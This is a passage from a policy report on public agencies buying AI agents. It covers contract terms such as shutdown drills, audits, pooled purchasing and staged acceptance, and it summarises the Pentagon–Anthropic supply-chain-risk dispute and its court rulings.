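| No new model version handles live letters until the office accepts its test results. | Version number in each log entry; the fixed set of 50 letters | Yes, if the office can trust the version number |
| The office can revoke the agent's access and cancel its queued jobs within five minutes, without the vendor's help. | A drill every three months | Yes |
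| The vendor pays the cost of correcting errors caused by a breach of these terms, up to £3 million. | Invoices and logs | The cost, yes; the cause may be open to dispute |
| The vendor exports all case notes within 30 days in an open format. | A sample loaded into another system | Yes |
| The agent acts responsibly and uses industry-leading safeguards. | No agreed test | No |

The vendor can always argue that it has met the last requirement, which makes that requirement the easiest to satisfy even though it sounds the strictest. The office should replace it with a maximum error rate and the access rules the office wants.

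If a contract defines an agent by what it does, such as requesting changes to files, a new official term won't alter the contract's scope. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" currently covers the same systems as "artificial intelligence" in US law, but that the legal definition may change.

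### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Vendors also bring their own terms, which can lead to disputes like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of what followed. In September 2025 the department insisted on "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed, and on 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in two notices under different laws.

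The courts have split on the two notices. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

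*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, including by the full court, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

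The judges disagreed about whether an openly declared restriction can count as a supply chain risk. The law covers suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took this to include arranging or controlling how the product works, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

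The argument for letting the state set the limits is that voters can remove a government but not a vendor's board, and that courts and legislatures already decide which military uses are lawful. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon believed the contract authorised.

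The argument for the vendor is that it knows best where its model is unreliable, and that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous. An "all lawful uses" term also offers little protection where no law covers the use, or where the customer interprets the law in secret. Anthropic argues that, under the ruling, a law aimed at hostile foreign actors could apply to every government contractor.

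A buyer can accept or reject limits that the vendor states before signature, but if the vendor can later add a restriction by updating the model, the buyer may lose a function it already relies on. A contract can prevent this by listing every restriction and requiring the buyer's consent to new ones. Such terms wouldn't have settled the Pentagon's case, because the department rejected the two restrictions themselves, but the department could have ended the contract for that reason alone. The designation also affected other contractors, which makes sense if their use of Claude creates the same risk, but it may make vendors less candid about their limits. Whoever sets the limits also needs controls outside the model to enforce them.

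A benefits office faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It should check whether the vendor's usage policy permits an agent to help decide who receives money. It also needs workable exit terms, because a dispute unrelated to benefits could make the vendor unavailable.

### Outside audits

A single office can't inspect a large developer, so it may hope to rely on someone else's audit. Illinois will require annual audits of certain AI developers from 2028. An office that signs a two-year contract in January 2027 might see only one audit before the contract ends.

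Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord is voluntary, so a buyer can't sue if a company drops its auditor.

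The buyer can, however, make the promise binding by requiring the vendor to keep an external auditor for the length of the contract and to hand over any findings about the model it supplies. The buyer also needs to check the auditor's terms, because a clean report is weaker evidence if the developer chooses and pays the auditor and limits the auditor's work.

Neither kind of audit would cover the benefits office's own set-up. An auditor could find that a developer manages its models well even if the office has given its agent a login that opens every file. Outside audits can support a safety case's claims about the vendor, but the office still has to test the limits it sets for the agent.

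### Where contracts fall short

GSA buys for the whole federal government but still had to retreat from parts of its first draft, and a town council has far less to offer a developer. Low prices can weaken a buyer further. In August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 each, and an agency that pays $1 can't put pressure on a vendor by withholding payment. A buyer in a hurry also has less time to negotiate. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a directive that calls for both speed and deeper partnerships with AI companies.

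Small authorities may also have no one who can write or check these terms. Even among the federal technology executives in the Market Connections survey, only 6% had a framework for governing vendors, according to GovExec.

Subcontractors also weaken the terms. The office might buy its agent from a local software firm, which rents a model from a developer, which rents servers from a cloud company. The firm can't promise 30 days' notice of a change if the developer gives it only ten. The GSA clause addresses this by passing duties down to subcontractors that handle government data. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, objected that the duties in the June draft were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the firm and may never see the office's data. The office would then have no one to ask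 about the model's training or earlier incidents, although it could keep the tested version indefinitely.

An office can also acquire an agent without buying one, because a vendor may add it to email or document software the office already licenses. No new contract is signed, so no terms are negotiated. The GSA clause normally excludes products in which the language model is incidental, so it might not cover an agent that began as a minor feature. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies that deploy agents shape the risks to others through their choice of default autonomy and safeguards. An office can make that choice itself by adding a sentence to its next licence requiring new agent features to stay off until the office approves them in writing.

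Finally, someone has to check that the clauses work. An office that never runs the quarterly drill won't know whether its shutdown right works in practice. Staff may also hesitate to enforce a clause if the only penalty is ending a contract they depend on. A smaller, automatic penalty, such as deducting 5% of the monthly fee for each missed drill, is easier to apply. The contract should name the person who makes the deduction, and someone outside the project should see the drill results.

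### Pooled purchasing and staged acceptance

Authorities can recover some bargaining power by buying together. If an inspection of a vendor's isolation costs £60,000, a council that spends £40,000 a year on its agent can't justify it. Fifty such councils could split the cost at £1,200 each, and their combined £2 million a year would give the vendor a reason to negotiate. They could also share one set of contract clauses and one specialist to enforce them.

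The shared inspection would cover only what the councils have in common. Each council would still have to test its own database and mail rules, though a shared list of tests would help. If pooling leads all fifty councils to use the same agent, one bad update reaches every claimant, and smaller vendors may lose the customers they need to survive. The councils could reduce both risks by approving two or three vendors under the same terms.

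Staged acceptance lets a buyer keep some bargaining power after signing. The benefits office could first let the agent work on copies of old letters and pay a fifth of the price once the isolation and log tests pass. The agent could then draft replies to live letters, with clerks sending them, and the office would pay more after a successful shutdown drill and 3,000 drafts without a serious error. The office would consider letting the agent change files only after that. Each stage needs its own test and a date by which the office may withdraw without a penalty.

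Vendors will object that they bear most of the cost before they know whether they will be paid. The office can address this by paying fairly for each completed stage, even if it doesn't proceed to the next. It should keep enough clerks to answer the letters until the last stage is over, because it would struggle to end the contract if nobody else could do that work.
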